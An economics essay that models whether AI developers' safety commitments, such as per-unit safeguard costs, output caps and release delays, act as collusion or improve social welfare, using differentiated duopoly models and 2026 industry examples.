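# Safety commitments by competing AI developers: collusive or welfare-improving?

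## The question and the two basic models of competition

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to limit what it builds, sells or releases, or to spend on safety. In July 2023 a group of frontier AI companies signed voluntary commitments backed by the White House. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), those commitments provided for technical collaboration on safety and led to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. By 2026 individual companies were withholding models from general sale and pausing training runs.

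Promises of this kind can be read in two ways. Competitors who all sell less, or all release later, act like a cartel, reducing output and raising prices at buyers' expense. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* lists price, release dates and evaluations among the things AI companies could collude on. But a market can also supply too much of something. If the use of AI harms people who neither sell nor buy it, sellers and buyers have little reason to hold back for their sake, and a company that does hold back can lose sales to its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this as a collective action problem. Each company gains speed by spending less on responsible development, and all of them can end up with less safety than they would prefer.

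The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a panel of contributors whether rival developers who agree that safety requires a slower rollout are engaged in ordinary cooperation under existing antitrust law or need special protection. The economic question is whether any harm prevented and any gain to firms outweigh the loss to buyers. Economists can compare these amounts using two standard models of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

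### Five kinds of commitment

Developers usually describe their safety promises by the danger they address, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. An economist cares more about which stage of the business a promise affects.

Some promises limit output or access. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It gave access to the launch partners of *Project Glasswing*, its program for securing critical software, and to more than 40 other organizations. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text, and the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic has since offered two versions of one underlying model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* goes only to vetted organizations, while Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance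 in risky areas.

Other safety commitments add a cost to each unit. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over the reasoning and actions of its strongest models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) being monitored. That estimate is for research workloads, and the overhead varies considerably among them. But monitoring also adds to the cost of serving customers, because OpenAI has built a similar monitor into the commercial service for Astra, a model that it rates as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

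A promise can also make the product safer for its buyer, as with the commercial monitor. If an Astra agent seems about to do something its user never authorized, the system pauses the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Buyers therefore get both protection and interruptions, and whether they would pay more for that combination is an empirical question.

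Firms also make promises about what they pursue. OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and it repeated the statement in August 2026 when it explained why it had slowed down. A mission statement affects the market only if managers act on it. It then works as a felt cost, meaning that the firm gives weight to harm and so behaves as if each sale cost more, although it spends no money. In the models below, felt and real costs push output in the same direction, but only real costs use up resources.

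Finally, developers delay training or release. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training under certain conditions but has since changed that pledge.

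Real announcements tend to combine several measures. For Astra alone, OpenAI restricted advanced cyber features to a group of testers, took on monitoring costs, gave buyers a check on runaway agents, and postponed parts of development and release. Each measure affects the market through a different channel, so judging them together would hide cases where one helps the public and another mostly helps the seller.

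### Profit, surplus and harm

A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would pay minus what they actually pay. A business that would pay up to $100 for a month of coding assistance but pays $30 has a surplus of $70.

Market welfare is the sum of profits and consumer surplus. A price rise doesn't change the welfare from units that people still buy, because it only moves money from buyer to seller. Welfare falls because some sales no longer happen, even though the buyer values the product at more than it costs to supply.

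External harm is damage from AI use to people other than the seller and the buyer. If an attacker uses a model to find a security flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital's losses are external harm. The definition excludes damage to the buyer because demand already reflects that risk, at least where the customer can see it. For example, a customer who expects an agent to damage some files will pay less for it. Social welfare is market welfare minus external harm.

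### Collusion as an effect and as an offense

A commitment is collusive in effect if it raises the firms' joint profits by lowering consumer surplus. This definition requires neither an agreement nor bad intent. One developer might cap its sales because it sincerely fears misuse. If prices then rise and its rival's profits rise by more than its own fall, the cap is collusive in effect.

The legal sense is narrower. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plaintiff suing under that prohibition has to show an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore identifies coordinated commitments as the risk, since a court could characterize them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow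 development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege an agreement and cite the companies' public statements as evidence, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), US courts generally condemn direct restraints on price and output without further inquiry, and judge other restraints by their effect on consumer welfare. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) focuses more on output restrictions than on price fixing, market allocation or information-sharing.

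A promise can be collusive in one sense but not the other. If a developer makes a promise alone, it can be collusive in effect and still lawful. A joint promise can run into legal trouble even when it prevents far more harm than it does to buyers, because a consumer welfare test, read literally, gives no weight to people who buy nothing.

### Two developers and their customers

Take a duopoly, a market with two sellers, whose products are similar without being identical. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, compared the two basic ways in which such a pair can compete. Brander and Spencer (2015), in *Endogenous Horizontal Product Differentiation under Bertrand and Cournot Competition*, use a demand system of the same type that is easy to fill with numbers. Let q1 and q2 be the quantities that the firms sell, and let p1 and p2 be their prices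 net of the cost of supplying a unit, so that a price of 4 means 4 above cost. Demand is then:

p1 = 10 − q1 − 0.5 q2

p2 = 10 − q2 − 0.5 q1

Each extra unit that firm 1 sells lowers the price it can get by 1 (the units are arbitrary). Each extra unit that firm 2 sells lowers firm 1's price by 0.5, because some customers see the two products as alternatives. If the 0.5 were 0, the products would be unrelated and each firm would have a monopoly; if it were 1, the products would be identical.

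These demand curves follow from an assumption about how much buyers value the two products together. Net of supply cost, the total value is:

V = 10(q1 + q2) − ½(q1² + q2²) − 0.5 q1q2

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from the products minus what they pay, p1q1 + p2q2. When both firms sell the same quantity q, it equals 1.5q². The model leaves out income effects, meaning that buyers' demand for AI does not change as they become richer or poorer, so consumer surplus and profit can be added together.

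### Competition in quantities

Under quantity competition, which economists call Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply and the market sets prices. Firm 1's profit is q1(10 − q1 − 0.5 q2). One more unit adds 10 − 2q1 − 0.5 q2 to that profit, and the firm expands until the addition reaches zero:

q1 = 5 − 0.25 q2

This is firm 1's reaction curve, its best output for any output of its rival. Firm 2's curve is the mirror image. The only pair of outputs that neither firm wants to change is 4 and 4. Price then exceeds cost by 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, so each firm earns 16, and consumer surplus is 1.5 × 16 = 24.

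Firm 1's reaction curve has a slope of −0.25. If firm 2 withdraws one unit, firm 1's price rises by 0.5, which makes expansion more attractive, so firm 1 adds a quarter of a unit. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when an increase by one firm leads its rival to cut back, and vice versa. A developer that promises to sell one unit less therefore removes only about three quarters of a unit from the market.

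### Competition in prices

Under price competition, or Bertrand competition, each firm chooses its price and buyers decide how much to take. To analyze it, solve the two demand equations for quantities. Firm 1 sells:

q1 = (20 − 4 p1 + 2 p2) / 3

Its profit is p1 times this quantity, and the best price for any price of the rival is:

p1 = 2.5 + 0.25 p2

Both firms end up at 3.33 above cost and sell 4.44 units each, for a profit of 14.8 per firm. Consumer surplus is 29.6.

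Here the reaction curve slopes upward, at +0.25. When a rival raises its price, customers move to firm 1, which then raises its own price, so prices are strategic complements. If a safety promise obliges one developer to charge more, its competitor raises its own price by a quarter as much, and buyers of both products pay more. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, derives both reaction functions for any number of firms. Substituting two firms and the numbers used here into his formulas gives the slopes of −0.25 and +0.25.

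Competition is stronger when firms compete on price than when they compete on quantity. A firm that takes its rival's quantity as given must cut its own price by 1 to sell one more unit, because the rival would lower its price to maintain its sales. If the firm instead takes the rival's price as given, it needs to cut its own price by only 0.75, because some of the extra sales come from the rival's customers. Both firms therefore expand more under price competition, since each expects to need a smaller price cut to do so.

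### The baseline

The first benchmark is the joint-profit maximum, the outcome that a perfect cartel of both firms would choose. If each firm produces q, joint profit is 2q(10 − 1.5q), which peaks at q = 3.33. The second benchmark is the maximum of market welfare alone, which occurs where the price just covers the cost of supply, at 6.67 units per firm.

| Outcome | Output per firm | Price above cost | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Market welfare |
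|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 56 |
| Price competition | 4.44 | 3.33 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 59.3 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 3.33 | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Greatest market welfare | 6.67 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the two firms move from quantity competition to the cartel outcome, together they gain 1.3 and buyers lose 7.3. If they start from price competition, they gain 3.7 and buyers lose 13. Buyers lose more than the firms gain, which is much of the reason economists dislike collusion. Collusion is also unstable. While its rival produces 3.33, either firm could raise its own profit from 16.7 to 17.4 by expanding output to 4.17, so the two will not stay at the cartel outcome unless something binds them, perhaps a credible public promise.

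Firms would rather compete in quantities than in prices because their profits are higher (16 rather than 14.8 in the table). Singh and Vives showed that if each firm can sign binding contracts with its customers on either price or quantity, and the products are substitutes, each firm does better with the quantity contract whatever its rival does. Developers therefore have a commercial motive, unrelated to safety, for committing to quantities.

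The ranking of the two forms of competition is fairly robust, with exceptions. Häckner found that when products are substitutes, prices are higher under quantity competition for any number of firms. But when quality differs widely, a firm with a much better product may earn more under price competition, because its weaker rivals hardly threaten it. In Brander and Spencer's model, firms can spend money to make their products more distinct. Price competitors start spending at less than a sixth of the effectiveness that quantity competitors would require, and they can end up with higher prices and profits as a result. Even then, consumer surplus stays higher under price competition.

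Firms that post prices may still compete in quantities. In Kreps and Scheinkman's 1983 model, firms first choose how much to produce, then set prices, and cannot sell more than they produced. The Cournot quantities are an equilibrium of this game. The choice between the two models therefore depends on how easily firms can expand output after setting prices. The Cournot model is the better guide where capacity is slow to build.

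### When less output is better

None of the figures in the table includes external harm. Payments between buyers and sellers cancel out, so market welfare is V, the total value net of supply cost. One more unit from firm 1 changes V by 10 − q1 − 0.5 q2, which equals p1, the firm's price above cost. If that unit also does external harm of h, it contributes p1 − h to social welfare, and society loses this amount if firm 1 sells one unit less.

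A small cut in output therefore raises social welfare only if the external harm of the last unit exceeds its price-cost margin. That margin is 4 under quantity competition, 3.33 under price competition, and 5 at the cartel outcome. If the harm is smaller than the margin, the last unit is still worth selling despite the harm. Firms with market power already sell less than they would if price equaled cost, so the more market power they have, the weaker the case for further restraint.

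Suppose that every unit does the same harm. The ranking of the outcomes then depends entirely on how large the harm is:

| Outcome | Social welfare, harm of 2 per unit | Social welfare, harm of 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition | 40 | 8 |
| Price competition | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 36.7 | 10 |
| Greatest market welfare | 40 | −13.3 |

At a harm of 2, the cartel is the worst of the four outcomes, and the socially ideal output is 5.33 units per firm, more than either kind of competition delivers. At a harm of 6, the cartel is the best of the four but still sells too much, since the ideal output is 2.67 units per firm. A commitment can therefore be collusive in effect and still improve social welfare. Showing that a commitment has raised profits at buyers' expense does not settle whether it should be allowed, and neither does showing that the danger it addresses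 is real.

Larger output cuts must prevent more harm per unit to be justified, because the margin widens as output falls. Moving from quantity competition to the cartel outcome removes 1.33 units and lowers market welfare by 6, so it is worthwhile only if harm exceeds 4.5 per unit. The rival's reaction does not change this threshold as long as both firms' products are equally harmful and earn equal margins. If firm 2 replaces a quarter of what firm 1 withdraws, the reduction in harm and the loss of market welfare both shrink by a quarter. They no longer shrink in proportion if firm 2's product is more harmful than firm 1's.

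The relevant harm is the harm that the eliminated uses would have caused, which can differ greatly from the average harm per use. A general price rise eliminates the uses that buyers value least, whether or not those uses are dangerous. A restriction on advanced cyber features targets dangerous uses directly, though it may also shut out defenders who value those features highly.

The margin in the rule is the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, excluding the cost of training the model. The bottom row of the baseline table is therefore a benchmark, not a forecast, because a firm that earns nothing above supply cost cannot pay for training. Developers with large training bills need wide margins to survive, and the wider the margin, the more harm the last sale must do before cutting it makes society better off.

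## Commitments that add a cost to every unit sold

Some safeguards run on every request. A classifier, a model that sorts text into harmless and dangerous, checks the user's request and the AI's answer. A monitor follows an agent's actions, and staff review the cases that the software flags. These safeguards raise the cost of supplying each unit of AI. Firms pass part of that cost on to buyers, who then buy less, so output falls as it would under a cap on sales. Unlike a cap, the safeguards also use up computing power and labor.

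### What developers spend on safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The researchers estimated its cost by counting the tokens each classifier would have to process in 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

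Anthropic has since made the screening much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, screens all traffic, and about 5.5% goes on to a separate classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic on a different model, it refused 0.05% of queries. Protection also seems to have improved. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system. That is little more than a quarter of the older design's rate, although a rate based on a single discovery is imprecise.

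*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar saving for Google's models, with probes outperforming language models used as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

OpenAI has reported higher costs for having a model reason about whether content breaks a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, even though small classifiers first picked out the content worth reviewing. If the other 84% served customers, the overhead was up to 19%, close to the 20% that OpenAI estimates for monitoring its research workloads. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that the reasoning approach can take a lot of time and compute, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still perform better. Training such a classifier is a fixed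 cost, which the company pays once regardless of how much it sells. In the models used here, fixed costs do not affect prices unless they drive a firm out of the market.

These figures are all shares of computing cost and exclude the pay of human reviewers. In the running example, suppose a unit costs 4 to supply, the same as the margin under quantity competition. A 25% overhead, slightly above the highest figures reported, then adds 1 to the cost of each unit, and a 1% overhead adds 0.04.

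### When every developer bears the cost

Suppose both firms promise a safeguard that costs 1 per unit and doesn't change how much buyers value the product. Each firm then keeps 1 less from every sale, so the 10 in its profit calculation becomes 9. Output per firm falls from 10/2.5 = 4 to 9/2.5 = 3.6 under quantity competition, and from 4.44 to 4 under price competition.

| | Quantity competition, before | Quantity competition, after | Price competition, before | Price competition, after |
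|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 4 | 3.6 | 4.44 | 4 |
| Price above original cost | 4 | 4.6 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Profit per firm | 16 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 12 |
| Consumer surplus | 24 | 19.4 | 29.6 | 24 |
| Market welfare | 56 | 45.4 | 59.3 | 48 |

The commitment leaves both firms and buyers worse off, so it is not collusive in effect and would be a poor cover for a cartel.

For each unit of added cost, the price rises by 0.6 under quantity competition and 0.67 under price competition. Economists call this ratio the cost pass-through. Bontems (2026), in *A Contribution Margin Approach to Imperfect Competition*, relates it to an index of competition, θ, which is 0 when competition drives price down to marginal cost and 1 when the firms act as a cartel. With linear demand and a constant cost per unit, pass-through is 1/(1 + θ), so buyers pay more of the added cost when competition is more intense.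 When firms compete on price, θ is the share of a firm's lost sales that leave the market instead of going to a rival. That share is one half in the example, while under quantity competition θ is two thirds.

*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) shows that when firms have market power, buyers and firms together lose more than the cost itself. For a small safeguard cost under quantity competition, buyers lose 0.6 and firms lose 0.8 for every 1 spent. The extra 0.4 is the market welfare lost on sales that no longer happen.

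If the safeguard adds the full cost of 1 per unit, market welfare falls by 10.6 under quantity competition. Of this, 7.2 is the cost of the safeguard on the 7.2 units the firms still sell in total, and 3.4 is the welfare lost on the 0.8 units they no longer sell. Under price competition, market welfare falls by 11.3. Social welfare rises only if the safeguard prevents more external harm than the loss in market welfare, which is about 1.3 per unit originally sold.

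The more harmful the product was, the less effective the safeguard has to be. If each unit does harm of 2, the safeguard has to remove 63% of the harm from the units still sold under quantity competition, and 59% under price competition. At a harm of 6, those figures fall to 14% and 12%. These percentages assume that no harm moves to a developer that hasn't made the commitment.

Anthropic's first classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training, which looks well above all these thresholds. But the share of attacks blocked can overstate the share of harm prevented, because attackers can try again and the few who succeed may be the most capable.

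A safeguard that doesn't improve safety is a particularly bad way to reduce output. Its only benefit is the harm avoided by selling 0.8 fewer units, so the harm per unit would have to exceed 13.3 to justify it. That is more than any buyer in the example would pay for a unit above its original cost. For a cap or a felt cost that removed the same 0.8 units, the threshold would be only 4.3 per unit, because neither uses up resources. This matters for regulators who treat spending on safety as a sign of sincerity. Spending makes a commitment less likely to be a disguised cartel, but if the safeguard doesn't work, the public is worse off than it would be with a plain restriction on output.

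### When a shared cost raises profits

A cost that falls on all competitors makes them all cut output, which brings the price closer to the cartel price and lets the firms recover part of the cost. Bontems gives the fraction recovered as (1 − θ) times pass-through, and profits rise if it exceeds 1. In the running example the fraction is 0.2 under quantity competition and 0.33 under price competition, so profits fall. But the example assumes linear demand, and the result can change when demand is curved.

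Seade (1983), in *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly*, derived the exact condition for identical firms, and published further work on it in 1985 under the title *Profitable Cost Increases and the Shifting of Taxation*. Let n firms compete in quantities of the same product. Each produces q at a constant cost of c per unit, and P(Q) is the price when total output is Q = nq. A firm expands until one more unit adds nothing to its profit:

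P + qP′ = c

P′ is the slope of the demand curve, which is negative. The condition depends on how fast that slope changes, measured by its elasticity:

E = −QP″ / P′

If E is 2, a 1% increase in output makes the demand curve about 2% flatter. For a straight line E is 0. Adding up the firms' conditions gives nP + QP′ = nc, and differentiating this with respect to cost gives the change in total output:

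dQ/dc = n / [P′(n + 1 − E)]

Multiplying by P′ gives the pass-through:

dP/dc = n / (n + 1 − E)

The market is stable only if n + 1 − E is positive. Price therefore rises by more than cost whenever E exceeds 1.

A firm's profit is (P − c)q, and the cost increase changes it in two ways. The margin on each of the q units changes by dP/dc − 1, which equals (E − 1)/(n + 1 − E). The firm also sells less, and since each lost unit carried a margin of −qP′, this costs it q/(n + 1 − E). Together:

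dπ/dc = q(E − 2) / (n + 1 − E)

Profits rise with cost if E is greater than 2. The number of firms affects the size of the gain but not its sign.

The condition is easier to interpret when the elasticity of demand is constant, so that a 1% price rise always reduces purchases by the same percentage, ε. Then E equals 1 + 1/ε, which exceeds 2 if demand is inelastic (ε below 1). Constant elasticity also makes price a fixed multiple of cost and profit a fixed share of revenue. When demand is inelastic, a higher price brings in more revenue, so profit grows too. With two firms and an elasticity of two thirds, a safeguard that raises the cost of supply by 10% raises the price by 10%, reduces sales by 6% and increases profits by 3%. Buyers lose, so a joint promise to adopt this safeguard would be collusive in effect, even if every dollar went to real safety work.

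A monopolist could never gain from a commitment that adds a cost to every unit it sells, because if a higher price would have raised its profit, it could have charged that price already. A firm with competitors would lose sales to them if it raised its price alone. Competitors can therefore gain from a shared cost that leads them all to raise prices, which they could not agree to do themselves.

Seade thought such gains might be about as likely as not if constant elasticity is the best approximation to demand. As an example, he said, without giving figures, that the large oil companies' profits rose when the price of crude jumped in the 1970s and fell back once buyers had time to adjust. The weakness of his argument is that the result depends largely on the assumed shape of demand. A linear demand curve rules out profitable cost increases and one with a constant elasticity below 1 guarantees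 them, yet both can fit the same observed price and quantity.

Pass-through, the price increase per dollar of added unit cost, is a better test. In Seade's model, profits rise only if pass-through exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two firms and 1.25 for five. If all developers adopt a safeguard and their prices rise by less than its cost per unit, they have not profited from it through this channel.

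When firms differ in size, a shared cost can help some and hurt others. *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits* shows that a firm gains if its market share is below a threshold, which in the notation above is 2(E − 1)/(nE). With two firms and an E of 1.5, the threshold is one third. A developer with a quarter of the market would then gain from a cost that both bear, because its larger rival cuts back more. The larger firm loses more than the smaller one gains, so the commitment still isn't collusive in effect, but the smaller firm has a commercial reason to support it.

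Profits can also stay exactly the same. In a model named after the economist Harold Hotelling, buyers are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with one seller at each end. Each buyer takes one unit and bears a mismatch cost of k times the distance to the chosen seller. The market is fully covered, meaning that everyone buys from one seller or the other. Firm 1 then sells ½ + (p2 − p1)/(2k), where prices now include the cost of supply, and its best price is:

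p1 = (p2 + c + k) / 2

Both firms charge their unit cost c plus a markup k, and each earns k/2. A safeguard that adds 1 to c adds 1 to both prices, so buyers pay for all of it and profits do not change. The model assumes full coverage, meaning that every customer still buys at the higher price, so the safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. That assumption is strong for AI, where many potential customers can do without the product, and it fails once the price exceeds what some buyers are willing to pay.

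Another exception is when the added cost drives a firm out of the market. Suppose that training the next model costs each firm 14. Under quantity competition, both firms can afford this when they earn 16 each without the safeguard, but not when they earn 13.0 each with it. If one leaves, the other becomes a monopolist and earns 20.3 before training costs. Joint profits after training rise from 4 to 6.3, while consumer surplus falls from 24 to 10.1. The safeguard is then collusive in effect, although a firm that expected to leave would be unlikely to promise it voluntarily.

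### When one developer acts alone

Now suppose only firm 1 adopts the safeguard, which adds a small cost to each unit it sells. Under quantity competition firm 1 sells 4 units, so the direct effect is to lower its profit by 4 times the added cost per unit. Firm 1 will also adjust its own output slightly, but this barely changes its profit because its output was already at the most profitable level.

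The rival's reaction adds to firm 1's loss. For each 1 of added cost, firm 1 cuts its output by 0.53, and firm 2 raises its own by a quarter of that, or 0.13. Each extra unit from firm 2 lowers the price firm 1 gets for each of its 4 units by 0.5, a loss of 2. This strategic effect costs firm 1 another 0.27, for a total of 4.27.

Under price competition, firm 1's direct loss is 4.44, because it sells more than under quantity competition. For each 1 of added cost, firm 1 raises its price by 0.53 and firm 2 raises its price by 0.13. Firm 2's increase sends some customers back to firm 1, which reduces firm 1's loss by 0.30 and leaves a total of 4.15. The same safeguard therefore costs a developer more than the direct loss if rivals respond by changing quantities, and less if they respond by changing prices.

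Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, used this difference to classify strategic investments. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) reached closely related results and introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements. An investment makes a firm tough if it hurts the rival and soft if it helps the rival. A safeguard with running costs makes a firm soft. If firm 1 alone bears a cost of 1 per unit, firm 2's profit rises from 16 to 17.1 under quantity competition, and from 14.8 to 16.0 under price competition.

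The best strategy then depends on how the rival responds. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* explains that a commitment to be soft is profitable if it makes rivals soft too (the "fat cat" strategy). If it would make them tough, the firm should avoid it (the "lean and hungry look"). The table applies the four strategies to safeguards and compares each with what the firm would do if its rival never reacted.

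| Investment | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a costly safeguard (makes the firm soft) | Lean and hungry look: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |
| Making safeguards cheaper to run (makes the firm tough) | Top dog: invest more | Puppy dog: invest less |

Anthropic's work on cheaper classifiers belongs in the bottom row. Under quantity competition, lower running costs bring the developer an extra benefit because rivals reduce their output. Under price competition, rivals cut their prices, which offsets some of the gain.

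The classification predicts only the direction of the strategic effects, which are small in this example. No developer would accept a direct loss of 4.44 to get 0.30 back, so a developer that adopts a costly safeguard alone needs some other motive, such as concern about harm or buyers who will pay for protection. The size of the overhead matters far more than the strategic effects. On the earlier assumption that a unit costs 4 to supply, a 25% overhead adopted by firm 1 alone reduces its profit from 16 to 12.0 under quantity competition, while a 1% overhead reduces it by about 0.17. If the rival adopted the 25% safeguard too, firm 1 would earn 13.0, so a developer that has already decided to pay for a safeguard has a reason to want the others bound as well.

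Safeguards may also affect rivals more directly than the classification allows. In *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, von Ungern-Sternberg points out that the classification assumes the investment does not shift the rival's reaction curve. A pure running cost satisfies this assumption, since firm 2's best response depends on firm 1's price or output, not on its computing bill. But a classifier that refuses harmless requests sends some customers to firm 2, increasing its demand even if firm 1's price is unchanged. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, this shift is probably negligible for most buyers, but it could be large for a biology lab or a security firm whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is designed to detect.

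## Commitments that limit output or access

A developer can also restrict supply directly by capping usage, selling only to selected customers, or limiting the computing power it runs. These commitments most resemble the actions of a cartel, which restricts supply to raise prices, and the firms keep any extra revenue from higher prices.

### When both developers cap their output

If both firms promise to sell at most 3.33 units each, the cap holds them to the cartel output, and the price is 5 above cost. The cap is therefore collusive in effect, whether the firms previously competed on quantity or on price.

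The cap can still raise social welfare if AI use does enough external harm. For quantity competitors, the harm must again exceed 4.5 per unit, so the cap lowers social welfare at a harm of 2 and raises it at a harm of 6. For price competitors, the cap removes 2.22 units and lowers market welfare by 9.3, so the threshold is 4.17. This threshold is lower because price competitors sell more without the cap, and buyers value those additional units less.

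The firms could also agree on a cap other than the cartel output. Society does best when price exceeds cost by the harm of the last unit. If each unit does harm h, the ideal cap is (10 − h)/1.5 units per firm. Under quantity competition, any joint cap between 2.67 and 4 units per firm leaves both firms at least as well off as no cap. The ideal cap lies in this range whenever harm is between 4 and 6, so two firms that care only about profit could accept it. At a harm of 6, they would earn 16 each, the same as without a cap.

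If the firms chose the cap themselves, however, they would set it at 3.33 regardless of the harm. That is too strict if harm is below 5 and too lax if it is above 5. At a harm of 4.5, a cap of 3.67 would slightly increase social welfare, while the firms' preferred cap would not increase it.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on capability rather than sales. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

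In the running example, a less capable product lowers the 10 in the demand equations. If it falls to 9 for both firms, quantity competitors each earn 13.0 instead of 16, the same loss as from a safeguard that costs 1 per unit. A joint limit on capability therefore raises profits only if developers save more on research and training than they lose on sales.

### When one developer caps its output

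If only firm 1 caps its output at 3.33 and the firms compete in quantities, firm 2 expands to 4.17, replacing a quarter of the 0.67 units that firm 1 withdrew. Firm 1's price rises to 4.58, but it sells fewer units, and its profit falls from 16 to 15.3. Firm 2 sells more units at a higher price, and its profit rises to 17.4.

Joint profits rise from 32 to 32.6, and consumer surplus falls from 24 to 21.2. The cap is therefore collusive in effect even though the firm that made the promise loses money.

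A selfish firm would rather commit to selling more. If firm 1 could fix its output before firm 2 chose, it would allow for firm 2's reaction and maximize:

q1(10 − q1 − 0.5(5 − 0.25 q1)) = q1(7.5 − 0.875 q1)

Firm 1's best output is 4.29. Economists call a firm in this position a Stackelberg leader. Firm 2 cuts its output to 3.93, and firm 1 earns 16.07. The gain is tiny, but it comes from selling more, so a quantity competitor has no commercial reason of this kind to promise to sell less. A developer that does so either has another motive or couldn't have sold more anyway. If it is short of chips, for example, a promise to limit sales may cost it nothing.

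### Voluntary export restraints

Under price competition, a firm can profit from unilaterally capping its output. The theory comes from international trade, where governments have often persuaded foreign producers to limit their own exports. Jones (1989), in *Voluntary Export Restraint*, describes these restraints as negotiated or induced restrictions that the exporter administers. Harris (1984), in *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'*, asks why an exporter would agree to one.

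In *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*, Krishna (1985) showed that when two firms compete on price, capping one firm's sales at their current level raises the prices and profits of both. She concluded that the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States may well have served both Japanese and American carmakers, at the expense of the United States as a whole.

Under quantity competition, capping firm 1 at its current sales of 4 units changes nothing, because firm 2 already takes those 4 units as given and firm 1 doesn't want to sell more.

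Price competitors respond differently. Each sells 4.44 units at 3.33 above cost, and firm 2 doesn't charge more because it would lose customers to firm 1. If firm 2 raises its price by 1, its sales fall by 1.33 units, and half of those sales go to firm 1. But if firm 1 has promised to sell no more than 4.44 units, it has to turn the new customers away. Some of them return to firm 2, so its sales fall by only 1 unit. Firm 2's best price is then 3.89 above cost, and its profit rises from 14.8 to 15.1.

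Firm 1 can also raise its price a little. If it charges more than 3.47, firm 2 earns more by undercutting it than by charging 3.89, so no pair of fixed prices is stable. In the equilibrium that Krishna found, the capped firm charges one price and its rival chooses randomly between two. With the numbers used here, firm 1 charges 3.47, while firm 2 charges 3.89 about 7% of the time and 3.37 otherwise. All three prices are above the original 3.33.

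Deneckere and Kovenock (1988), in *Capacity-Constrained Price Competition when Unit Costs Differ*, argue that equilibria in which firms randomize their prices capture the price fluctuations and lasting price differences seen in many markets, although AI developers presumably don't set prices at random.

The table compares unilateral caps under the two forms of competition, using averages where prices vary. The last column gives the external harm per unit above which the cap raises social welfare, assuming both products are equally harmful.

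| | Total output | Capped firm's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition, no cap | 8 | 16 | 16 | 24 | |
| Quantity competition, cap at 3.33 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Price competition, no cap | 8.89 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 29.6 | |
| Price competition, cap at current sales (4.44) | 8.74 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 28.7 | 3.5 |
| Price competition, cap at 3.33 | 7.76 | 14.4 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

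A promise merely to stop growing is therefore collusive in effect under price competition. It would also be hard to recognize as collusive, because about 93% of the time firm 1 sells 4.28 units, less than its cap allows, and an observer could easily conclude that the cap has no effect. Firm 1 also gains from tighter caps, down to about 3.75 units. Below that, it loses more from lower sales than it gains from the higher price.

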